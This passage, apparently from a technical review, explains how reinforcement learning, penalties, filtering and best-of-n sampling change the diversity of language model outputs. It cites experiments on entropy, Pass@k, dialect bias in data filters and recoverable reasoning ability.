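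They suspect the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. The formula assumes that each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. But developers usually train language models with AdamW, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones and scales each parameter's step separately, so the logits don't move as the formula predicts. Shared parameters could also weaken the relationship. So could the use of new problems at each step, because the model may be more or less certain about those for reasons unrelated to the last update.

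The formula therefore seems to predict the direction of a large, deliberate change better than it predicts small movements from one step to the next. Tang and colleagues multiplied some advantages by 5 and watched the effect build up over many steps, which would make it easier to distinguish from noise.

### Questions without a single right answer

Many questions have no answer that a program can check. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to open-ended medical questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on two Chinese datasets, one on urology and one on medicine more generally. The reward combined the answer's format, wording overlap with a reference answer, relevance and an AI judge's assessment of the reasoning. An answer counted as positive if its reward was at least the average for its group of four, and as negative otherwise.

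As in mathematics, entropy fell with positive-only training and rose with negative-only training. The effect on quality depended on the measure. On general medicine, the positive-only model scored 0.783 with the judge, and the negative-only model scored 0.544. The negative-only model scored higher on overlap with the reference answer (0.194 vs. 0.147) and on relevance (0.792 vs. 0.688).

Overlap and relevance are measured by comparing each answer with a reference, not with the model's other answers. A model could therefore score well on both by giving the same good answer every time. Zeng and colleagues interpret the higher overlap and relevance as signs of greater diversity, but the only evidence for greater diversity is entropy.

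They also tried several weightings and concluded that wrong answers should have five times the weight of right ones. This ratio gave the highest overlap and relevance on urology. On general medicine, relevance was highest at ten to one, and no single ratio was best on both measures.

One safeguard of negative-only training is that penalties stop once the model no longer makes mistakes. Defining a mistake as any answer below the group's average removes this safeguard, because almost every group will contain such answers, however good the model becomes. This may be why entropy rose out of control in the urology runs with negative-only training, and also when right answers had a weight of 0.2.

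Zeng and colleagues' remedy sets the weight on positive answers to 0.2 times the ratio of current entropy to starting entropy, so the weight rises to 0.4 if entropy doubles. Entropy and answer length remained stable with this rule, but answers hardly improved. The average of four urology scores was 0.664, compared with 0.662 for negative-only training and 0.655 for GRPO.

### Entropy surges in agents

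Agents carry out tasks over many steps, calling tools or acting in a simulated environment. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) found that penalties contributed to sudden surges of entropy while such agents were training. The experiments used small Llama and Qwen models on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld) and shopping on a simulated website (WebShop). Training rewarded successful attempts and penalised failed ones, using GRPO and a related method.

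Entropy fell at first, as the models learned the required format for their actions, then repeatedly rose sharply and fell again. Li and colleagues attribute the surges to the similarity between successful and failed attempts. For example, two shopping attempts may differ only in the product chosen. The model represents them almost identically, so making the failed attempt less likely also makes the successful one less likely.

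Suppose attempt j has advantage A_j, and let c_j be the average overlap between its gradient and the gradients of all the attempts in its group. For a small step, the average log probability of the group changes by

η Σ_j A_j c_j.

Suppose two attempts succeed with an advantage of +1 and an overlap of 1, and two fail with an advantage of −1 and an overlap of 1.5. The sum of advantage times overlap is 2 − 3 = −1, so the attempts become less likely on average, even though the rewards and penalties are equal in size. When the model already favours these attempts, probability shifts from them to less likely behaviour and entropy rises. Likelihood displacement in preference training is also worst when the preferred and rejected answers are similar.

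Just before a surge in a WebShop run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, failed attempts overlapped more with the rest of the group than successful ones did. Afterwards, the difference largely disappeared. Li and colleagues argue that the surge makes attempts more varied, which reduces the overlap and lets successful attempts recover. As the model settles on the successful attempts, its attempts become similar again and the cycle restarts.

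The added variety was mostly unhelpful. Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts from saved versions of each model and found that during surges, the models repeated more sentences within an attempt and more often chose product features that were not on the webpage. Entropy and repetition therefore rose together, although repetition usually goes with low entropy. Some of the damage lasted. An attempt with repeated sentences can still succeed, and training then rewards the repetition too. In one run with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, rewards fell to zero after a surge and training never recovered.

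Their remedy, SEAL, adds a small classifier during training that predicts from the model's internal representations whether each token came from a successful attempt. Training the classifier and the model together makes the representations of successful and failed attempts more distinct, so penalties on failed attempts have less effect on successful ones. The surges became milder and sentence repetition fell. On WebShop, success with GRPO rose from 77 to 80 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from zero to 80 per cent for the Llama model whose training had collapsed. These gains are consistent with Li and colleagues' explanation that overlapping gradients caused the surges, but the classifier also trains the model to recognise success, which could have helped even if that explanation were wrong.

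## Does filtering out bad examples narrow a model?

Filtering makes an output less likely by keeping it out of the training data, so no penalty shifts probability onto the model's most likely answer. A perfect filter would leave the relative probabilities of the remaining answers unchanged. Real filtering often changes them because samples are small, developers repeat the process over several rounds, and filters remove good examples along with bad ones.

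### What a perfect filter does

Suppose a model answers the sea-mammal question with "dolphin" with probability 0.5, "whale" with 0.2 and "shark" with 0.3. A developer samples a huge number of answers, deletes every "shark" and trains a model that matches the rest exactly. Each surviving answer then has probability

p(answer) / P(kept),

where P(kept) is the total probability of the answers that pass the filter, here 0.7. "Dolphin" rises to 0.71 and "whale" to 0.29, so "dolphin" is still 2.5 times as likely as "whale". One full log p step against "shark" would have raised that ratio to 3.4.

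Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.60, but only because filtering removed the mistake. Filtering can also raise entropy if the mistake was the dominant answer. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.9 and two right answers have 0.05 each. Filtering out the wrong answer raises each right answer to 0.5, and entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.69.

The KL divergence of the filtered model from the original is −log P(kept), or 0.36 in the sea-mammal example. A single round of filtering therefore can't change a model much if it removes a small share of the outputs.

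### How real filtering changes the odds

If a filter keeps answer i with probability k_i, the answer's new probability is proportional to p_i k_i, where p_i is its old probability. Suppose a checking program accepts every "dolphin" answer but wrongly rejects half of the "whale" answers. If "dolphin" starts out 2.5 times as likely as "whale", it becomes 5 times as likely after one round of filtering and retraining, 10 times after two and 20 times after three.

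Small samples can also narrow a model, even with a perfect filter. If each round keeps n answers and the new model copies their proportions, the chance that two of its answers differ is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n per round. With eight kept answers, that chance falls on average from 0.41 to 0.11 after ten rounds. Every run eventually produces only one answer, which is "whale" in 29 per cent of runs and "dolphin" in the rest.

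Rare outputs are the most likely to be lost. An output with a probability of 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and if it doesn't appear, a model that copied the sample exactly would never produce it again. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues, who found that the rare parts of a distribution disappear when models train repeatedly on model-generated data, and Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that quality or diversity declines when each generation of models gets too little fresh human data.

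Another cause is that training approaches the filtered distribution in small steps. In the example, the first fine-tuning step with η = 1 raises the logit of "dolphin" by 0.21 and that of "whale" by 0.09, which increases the odds of "dolphin" over "whale" from 2.5 to 2.8. Later steps undo this increase if the dataset is fixed, because the loss is lowest when the model matches the data. But if the developer samples new answers after every step, the new data reflect the higher odds, so later steps don't undo the increase.

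In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a question with several equally good answers and one bad one. They compare REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that in this case updates only on good answers, with a simplified GRPO. They prove that without a KL penalty, both methods end up giving all the probability to a single good answer. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good answers in their original proportions. The proof covers one question, logits that can be adjusted separately, and unlimited training, so it doesn't show how fast a real model would narrow.

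### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers can use it when a model answers a user, or fine-tune a model on the winners, as Meta did with Llama 2. The chance that the winner is a particular answer y is

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

where F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower.

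Only the ranking matters, so a tiny difference in score can have a large effect. If "whale" scores slightly higher than "dolphin", the software picks it whenever it appears among the 16 answers, and its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.97. If "dolphin" scores slightly higher, the software picks "whale" only about once in 65,000 attempts. If they tie and the software picks at random, the odds of "dolphin" over "whale" stay at 2.5 to 1.

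*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is at most log n − (n−1)/n. Researchers had often stated this upper bound as the exact value. For n = 16 the bound is 1.84, but if a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The bound is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long texts.

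One round of best-of-16 can narrow a model only so much, because the KL divergence from the original model is at most 1.84 nats. Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before, whereas RLHF with a small β can multiply an answer's odds by far more. Repeated rounds can exceed these limits. If a model learns the best-of-16 distribution perfectly and the developer repeats the process, the result is the same as applying best-of-256 to the original model. Starting from 1,000 equally likely answers with different scores, the effective number of answers falls to about 160 after one round and 11 after two.

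### Rejection sampling against reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its own right answers and discards the wrong ones. This is close to positive-only reinforcement learning, which made a mathematics model's outputs less diverse in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared rejection sampling with methods that also penalise wrong answers. They trained two models on mathematics problems, sampling four answers per problem in each round. RAFT is plain rejection sampling, and RAFT++ adds clipping and a correction for answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model. The table gives average accuracy on three tests.

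| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce, with penalties | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce, without uniform prompts | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without training on any wrong answers. It learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Entropy also fell much faster under RAFT++, and Xiong and colleagues argue that the model had stopped exploring. When they raised the clipping limit on increases in a token's probability from 20 to 28 per cent for the Llama model, entropy stayed steadier and later results improved, which supports their explanation. However, they measured diversity only through entropy and did not report Pass@k for large k.

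The last row of the table shows Reinforce with penalties after dropping every prompt whose four answers were all right or all wrong. Dropping the all-wrong prompts gave most of the gain, so filtering can remove harmful penalties as well as bad examples to imitate.

### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

Filtering by correctness also changes which problems a model learns from. If a model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time, eight attempts at each produce an average of 7.2 correct answers to the first and 0.4 to the second. About 95 per cent of the kept answers then come from the easier problem.

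*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) measured this imbalance for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, which almost always solved about 40 per cent of the problems and almost always failed on about 18 per cent. Harder problems also produced a wider range of mistakes, all of which the filter discards. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that a model needs many samples to produce one acceptable solution when its probability is concentrated on wrong reasoning. At a success rate of 1 per cent, eight attempts produce nothing usable 92 per cent of the time.

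One remedy is to sample more from hard problems, but this takes a lot of compute. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) instead gives the model hints, such as the answer, a worked explanation or a few more steps of the solution after each failure. This should bring more hard problems into the training data, although the hints also steer the model towards particular ways of solving them.

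Developers can also filter out good answers that are already common. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) analyses a rule that discards a correct solution if the model gives it a probability above (1 − ε)/M, where M is the number of valid solutions and ε is a small margin. With two right answers and ε = 0.1, training would skip "dolphin" whenever its probability was above 0.45, so that "whale" could become more likely. In theory, with a small learning rate, every valid solution ends up with at least the threshold probability. For most real problems, though, M is unknown.

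### What happens over several rounds?

Self-training experiments differ in how much diversity the model loses. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that Qwen-1.5 models stopped improving on mathematics problems within four rounds of self-improvement, while their diversity, measured by Pass@k, declined. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, Pass@32 barely changed over three rounds for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. On a set of logic puzzles, Pass@1 rose from 31.0 to 44.1 per cent, while Pass@32 rose only from 78.0 to 78.8. On mathematics problems, Pass@1 rose from 75.8 to 78.3 and Pass@32 from 93.8 to 94.0. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts, but it solved hardly any new ones.

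How developers select training data can affect how varied a model's outputs remain. *DIVE* (2025) chose examples for variety during self-improvement, and its models' outputs stayed more varied than those of ordinary self-improved models on six measures. The gap widened with each round.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tests the filter most directly. It trains models on their own code to cover more of the possible solutions to a problem, and it compared training on all the generated solutions with training on only those that passed the tests. Filtering improved Pass@1 on all three benchmarks. With many attempts per problem, filtering made no clear difference on two benchmarks and helped slightly on the third, so removing wrong answers did not narrow the model here. The method already encourages each solution to differ from earlier ones, so ordinary self-training might not do as well.

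### Training only on good solutions

A model can also narrow when it trains on a fixed set of good solutions and never samples its own. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 mathematics problems with solutions, then sampled 100 answers to each test problem. Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Gemma's answers, sequences of calculations and wording all became less varied, until the model put most of its probability on a single solution to each problem.

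A model that matched the training data would keep the variety of that data, as Skobelev and colleagues found with opinion surveys. Dang and colleagues suspect that models overfit instead. When a simple classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, further training keeps increasing its weights and pushes its predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1. A language model that behaves similarly would become very confident even on test problems it gets wrong. It would then solve some problems nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, which lowers Pass@k for a given average accuracy.

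The proposed remedy for the lost variety is to average the weights of an early and a late version of the fine-tuned model. The averaged model had a higher Pass@1 than the late version and a higher Pass@k than the early one. Raising the late version's temperature made its answers more varied but less accurate, and its Pass@k never reached the averaged model's. Much of the lost variety must have been recoverable from the earlier weights.

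Pass@k does not always decline. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on 114,000 science, mathematics and coding questions, diversity fell but Pass@k kept rising, though more slowly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent collapse in models trained with reinforcement learning, whose Pass@5 and Pass@10 mostly rose along with Pass@1. Those results come from a different kind of training, so they don't contradict the fine-tuning experiments.

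### Whose text do pretraining filters remove?

Developers also filter the web text used in pretraining, usually to remove offensive or badly written pages. The filters' mistakes affect some groups of writers more than others.

An early study, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), tested four ways to make GPT-2 less offensive. One fine-tuned the model on comments that people had labelled as harmless, and the other three steered or screened its output. The fine-tuned model and the two steered models became worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those that were in African-American English or mentioned minority identities. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels.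 Annotators often mistake African-American English for offensive language, and many offensive comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of offensive language.

Quality filters have a similar problem. OpenAI selected web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest, and all the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. The scores didn't track accuracy, since reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Among Pulitzer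 Prize-winning works, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

More recent filters still favour some dialects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. They also counted documents in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, with and without its banned-word list. The list removes about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those that a classifier identified as African American Language. By the formula for imperfect filters, the odds of drawing such a document fall by about a third. However, the classifier makes many mistakes, and native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked. The list also removed many texts that these speakers considered stereotyped or inappropriate, so some of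 the loss was intended.

These studies show that filters change the mix of acceptable text, but none measured how much less varied this makes a model's output.

### Is it better to keep some bad text?

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model less likely to produce such text but also less able to identify it. Filtering for quality also made the model worse at identifying toxic text, and it made the model's output more toxic.

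*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn from toxic text and then avoid producing it. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. Models trained on more of these posts produced more toxic text by default, but their internal representation of toxicity was clearer. A simple classifier applied to individual parts of the network identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average in the 25 per cent model than in the clean one, and more parts of the network specialised in the task.

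Li and colleagues used this representation to steer the models, shifting the activity of 30 attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) away from the direction associated with toxicity. With steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data produced less toxic output than models trained on none, but the benefit reversed at higher proportions.

The proposed explanation uses a measure called entanglement, which is the largest overlap between one concept's direction in the network and any other concept's. In a toy model with more concepts than dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity behaves the same way in a language model, filtering out toxic text makes later corrections less precise, because pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it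 away from unrelated concepts. This could reduce variety in acceptable text, but the language model experiment measured toxicity and general ability, not diversity.

The case for filtering is stronger when developers want a model to lack a capability altogether. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data gives open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, safeguards that resist tampering. Developers in this case want a narrower model. Steering would be of little use here because anyone with the weights could turn it off.

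### Filtering, penalising and labelling compared

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering with other treatments of bad text under the same conditions. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, aiming to avoid offensive text, personal information or badly formatted Python code. They trained one model only on documents that passed a filter. They trained another on good passages in the usual way and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the bad ones. They trained a third on all the text, with a label before each sentence or line marking it as good or bad, and gave it the "good" label when generating text.

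Labelling usually gave the best balance between avoiding bad text and keeping general ability. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than any other method in the experiments on personal information and code. Unlikelihood greatly reduced toxicity but helped only slightly with personal information and code.

For the models trained to avoid offensive text or personal information, Korbak and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of all the words in 2,048 samples and by the share of distinct words within each sample. The last column of the table gives the toxicity models' average score on a set of language-understanding tests after fine-tuning.

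| Treatment of bad text | Entropy of words across samples | Repetition within a sample | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Baseline | Baseline | 72.1 |
| Filtering | Somewhat lower | Close to baseline | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | Close to baseline | Slightly higher | 68.8 |
| Labelling | Lower | Close to baseline | 71.4 |

The differences in diversity were small, and no method caused a collapse. Filtering narrowed the vocabulary slightly more than the penalty did, while the penalty made individual texts slightly more repetitive. Welleck and colleagues, by contrast, found that using unlikelihood against repeated words reduced repetition. A likely reason for the difference is that Korbak and colleagues penalised whole sentences, not just the words at fault.

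The lower entropy under filtering has at least two possible causes besides a loss of acceptable variety. Removing offensive words or people's names reduces the number of different words even if nothing else changes. The filtered model was also trained for the same number of tokens as the others, so it was trained on a smaller set of documents several times. More clean text might have avoided some of the loss.

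On programming problems, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts, and unlikelihood scored lowest. This suggests that filtering preserved a useful range of solutions, at least for code. These models were all tiny by current standards. Korbak and colleagues cite a follow-up with a much larger model, Google's PaLM 2, in which labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data gave good results on toxicity.

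## Does lost diversity limit what reinforcement learning can discover?

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model samples, so it can't reinforce a good approach that the model has stopped producing. Diversity lost early in training can therefore limit what the model learns later. In many open models, reinforcement learning raises accuracy on a single attempt without increasing the number of problems the model can solve when given hundreds of attempts at each one. Researchers disagree about whether this comes from the method itself or from how they usually apply and measure it.

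### How an approach drops out of training

In the sea-mammal example, "whale" had a probability of 0.2 and was missing from about one in six samples of eight answers, and rewards for "dolphin" then lowered its probability further. A rarer approach, with a probability of 0.01, is missing from 92 per cent of such samples, and one with a probability of 0.001 is missing from 99.2 per cent.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, calculate how fast two right answers move apart. If their probabilities are p_1 and p_2, a group of K samples changes the log-odds between them by an average of

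η A K (p_1 − p_2),

where A is the advantage of a right answer. The more common answer therefore pulls ahead faster as the gap widens. An answer much rarer than 1/K seldom appears in a group at all, and Lochab and colleagues argue that it can't recover. In a simulation with three right outputs, GRPO concentrated probability on whichever one started ahead. When all three started level, chance picked the winner.

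The drift is a little less severe in real models. It slows as mistakes disappear, because A shrinks towards zero. An approach that has become rare on one problem can also recover if it keeps earning rewards on others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

On a hard problem, the only approach that works may already be rare in the model's outputs. If all eight sampled answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, argue that such problems can get harder, because easier problems in the same batch determine the whole update. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and grouped the training questions by how many of the base model's 256 answers were correct. Accuracy rose by 37 percentage points on questions with 65 to 128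 correct answers, but by 0.6 points on those with one to four and 0.5 points on those with none.

After training, the model never solved 17 per cent of the new questions that the base model had solved one to four times. Some of these losses would have occurred without any training, because a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in a fresh set of 256 attempts.

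### Accuracy and entropy level off together

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. On average, 73 per cent of the entropy loss and 76 per cent of the accuracy gain came within the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, these figures had reached 94 and 93 per cent, so accuracy improved very little in the last two-thirds of training.

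They found that a simple formula fits the relationship between accuracy R and average token entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Since exp(H) is roughly the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among, accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the formula implies a ceiling of b − a. With a = 20 and b = 60, for example, accuracy is 27 per cent at an entropy of 0.5 and 38 per cent at 0.1, and it can never exceed 40 per cent.

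Cui and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three reinforcement learning algorithms followed the same curve.

None of this shows that falling entropy causes the plateau. Rewarding a correct answer that the model was already likely to give raises accuracy and lowers entropy in the same update. Once the model gets most of the learnable problems right, updates weaken, so both quantities would level off even if entropy had no influence on accuracy.

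A better test is to keep entropy from falling and see whether accuracy improves. Cui and colleagues tried adding an entropy bonus to the training objective. Weights of 0.001 or less had little effect, and a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A KL penalty also stabilised entropy but made accuracy worse. More targeted methods raised both entropy and accuracy, but Cui and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the level of entropy they imposed and accuracy.

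The ceiling therefore applies to ordinary training, and a different procedure can exceed it. Cui and colleagues say the formula may not be universal, because researchers using other models or off-policy data have seen different patterns.

### Do base models already contain the answers?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) opened a dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version.

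Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5 per cent of attempts. Its Pass@1 is 5 per cent and its Pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. If training raises the success rate to 90 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, Pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and Pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

Within a single training run, Yue and colleagues saw Pass@1 on the training problems rise from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while Pass@256 steadily fell. Six algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped only slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left Pass@1 about the same but made Pass@128 much lower. Similarly, stronger KL penalties made summaries less diverse in Kirk and colleagues' experiments.

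They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions easier to sample but adds no new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

One objection is that base models may be guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

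Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, extended the objection using a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts a correct answer only if an AI judge also approves the written reasoning behind it, called the chain of thought. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also prove that GRPO raises the probability of sound reasoning on average, if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. The proof concerns the total probability of sound reasoning, so it doesn't rule out the loss of particular sound approaches.

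The new measure is reliable only if its judge can detect errors in a solution. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 90 per cent of the original solutions and 92 per cent of the altered ones. Two larger judges accepted both kinds at equal rates.

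This weakens Wen and colleagues' reply without refuting it. A judge that misses one wrong number might still detect that a solution lacks a real argument, as lucky guesses often would. The measure does separate guesses from approved solutions for the older Qwen2.5 models, one of which Wen and colleagues tested. It lowered their scores by an average of 19.7 points, compared with 4.1 for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues also found that raising the limit on answer length could increase Pass@64 by more than 50 points, so some apparent limits on a model's ability may be due to the length limit instead.

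Kim and colleagues offer different evidence that training adds something. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised test accuracy only from 62.6 to 63.4 per cent. Fine-tuning it on the trained model's correct answers raised accuracy to 74.2 per cent, almost matching the trained model's 74.8. Kim and colleagues infer that answers like the trained model's were absent from the base model's output before training, but they used at most eight correct answers per question, too few to show that the base model would never write similar ones.

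### Longer training and outside help

Many of the disputed experiments were fairly short, so longer training might reach solutions they missed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and others that reports statistically significant gains in Pass@K for up to 1,024 attempts. But extra steps alone may not be enough. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one run in which coding scores dropped sharply when training continued, and others in which progress stalled as the policy moved suddenly away from the reference model. The researchers fixed this by replacing the reference model with the current policy and clearing the optimiser's stored information. The KL penalty then no longer pulled the model back towards its original behaviour, and training could continue.

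Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead addressed problems that give no signal because every answer is wrong. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 such problems, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised Pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

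The size of the gain is uncertain because two of the three tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each. If each test counts equally and the third didn't change, 9.8 points amounts to about nine more AIME problems per model. The new solutions came from a teacher, so the result also fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let a model solve problems beyond its base model's range. Kim and colleagues add that distillation widened this range only when the teacher's answers contained new knowledge. Answers to questions the student could already solve improved its accuracy without widening its range.

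Together, these experiments support the conclusion that ordinary RLVR on small and medium-sized open models mostly makes existing solutions more common and often makes some rare ones rarer. They don't show that reinforcement learning can't discover anything, and Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration or interaction with an environment might give different results.

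### What stronger models can and can't settle

Progress since 2025 makes the broader claim look doubtful. In July 2025, when the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved before.

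This rules out the idea that the methods used to build AI systems had reached their limit in 2025, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. A new model can also benefit from better pretraining, solutions written by people or other models, and more computing power when it answers. Yue and colleagues' claim compares a trained model with its own base model, so testing it here would require sampling Astra's base model many times on the same problems, with the same tools and length limits.

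Even if reinforcement learning only sharpened existing abilities, the result could look like discovery. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It would write the whole proof once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises success on each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the proof 35 per cent of the time. The base model could already produce each step, but nobody would have found the proof by sampling from it.

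### Limiting the updates that narrow a model

A common remedy for entropy loss is asymmetric clipping, or clip-higher, which Jin and colleagues also tested. It raises the limit on how much an update can increase a rewarded token's probability from the usual 20 per cent to 28 per cent. This mainly helps rare tokens, because the usual limit stops a token with a probability of 0.01 at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent without exceeding 1.

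Cui and colleagues target the tokens that drive entropy down. They score each token by subtracting the batch averages from its log probability and its advantage, then multiplying the two differences. Likely tokens in right answers and unlikely tokens in wrong ones score highly. The scores are very uneven. At the start of one run, the top 0.02 per cent averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

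Their method Clip-Cov leaves about 2 in 10,000 tokens out of the update, chosen at random from those with high scores. KL-Cov keeps the top-scoring tokens but penalises changes in their probabilities. The table shows percentage accuracy for Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics.

| Training | 7B, average of seven tests | 32B, average of seven tests | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
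| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

KL-Cov's 15-point gain on AIME 2024 is averaged over 32 answers per problem, which reduces the effect of luck in sampling. But the test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to solving four or five more per attempt. The table gives accuracy on single attempts, so it doesn't show whether the models kept more ways of solving each problem.

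KL-Cov did much worse when Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026) reran it with the original code in *Back to Basics*. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KL-Cov averaged 27.8 per cent Pass@1 on six mathematics tests, compared with 37.6 per cent for GRPO, although its Pass@32 was three points higher. Li and colleagues report that training was sometimes unstable.

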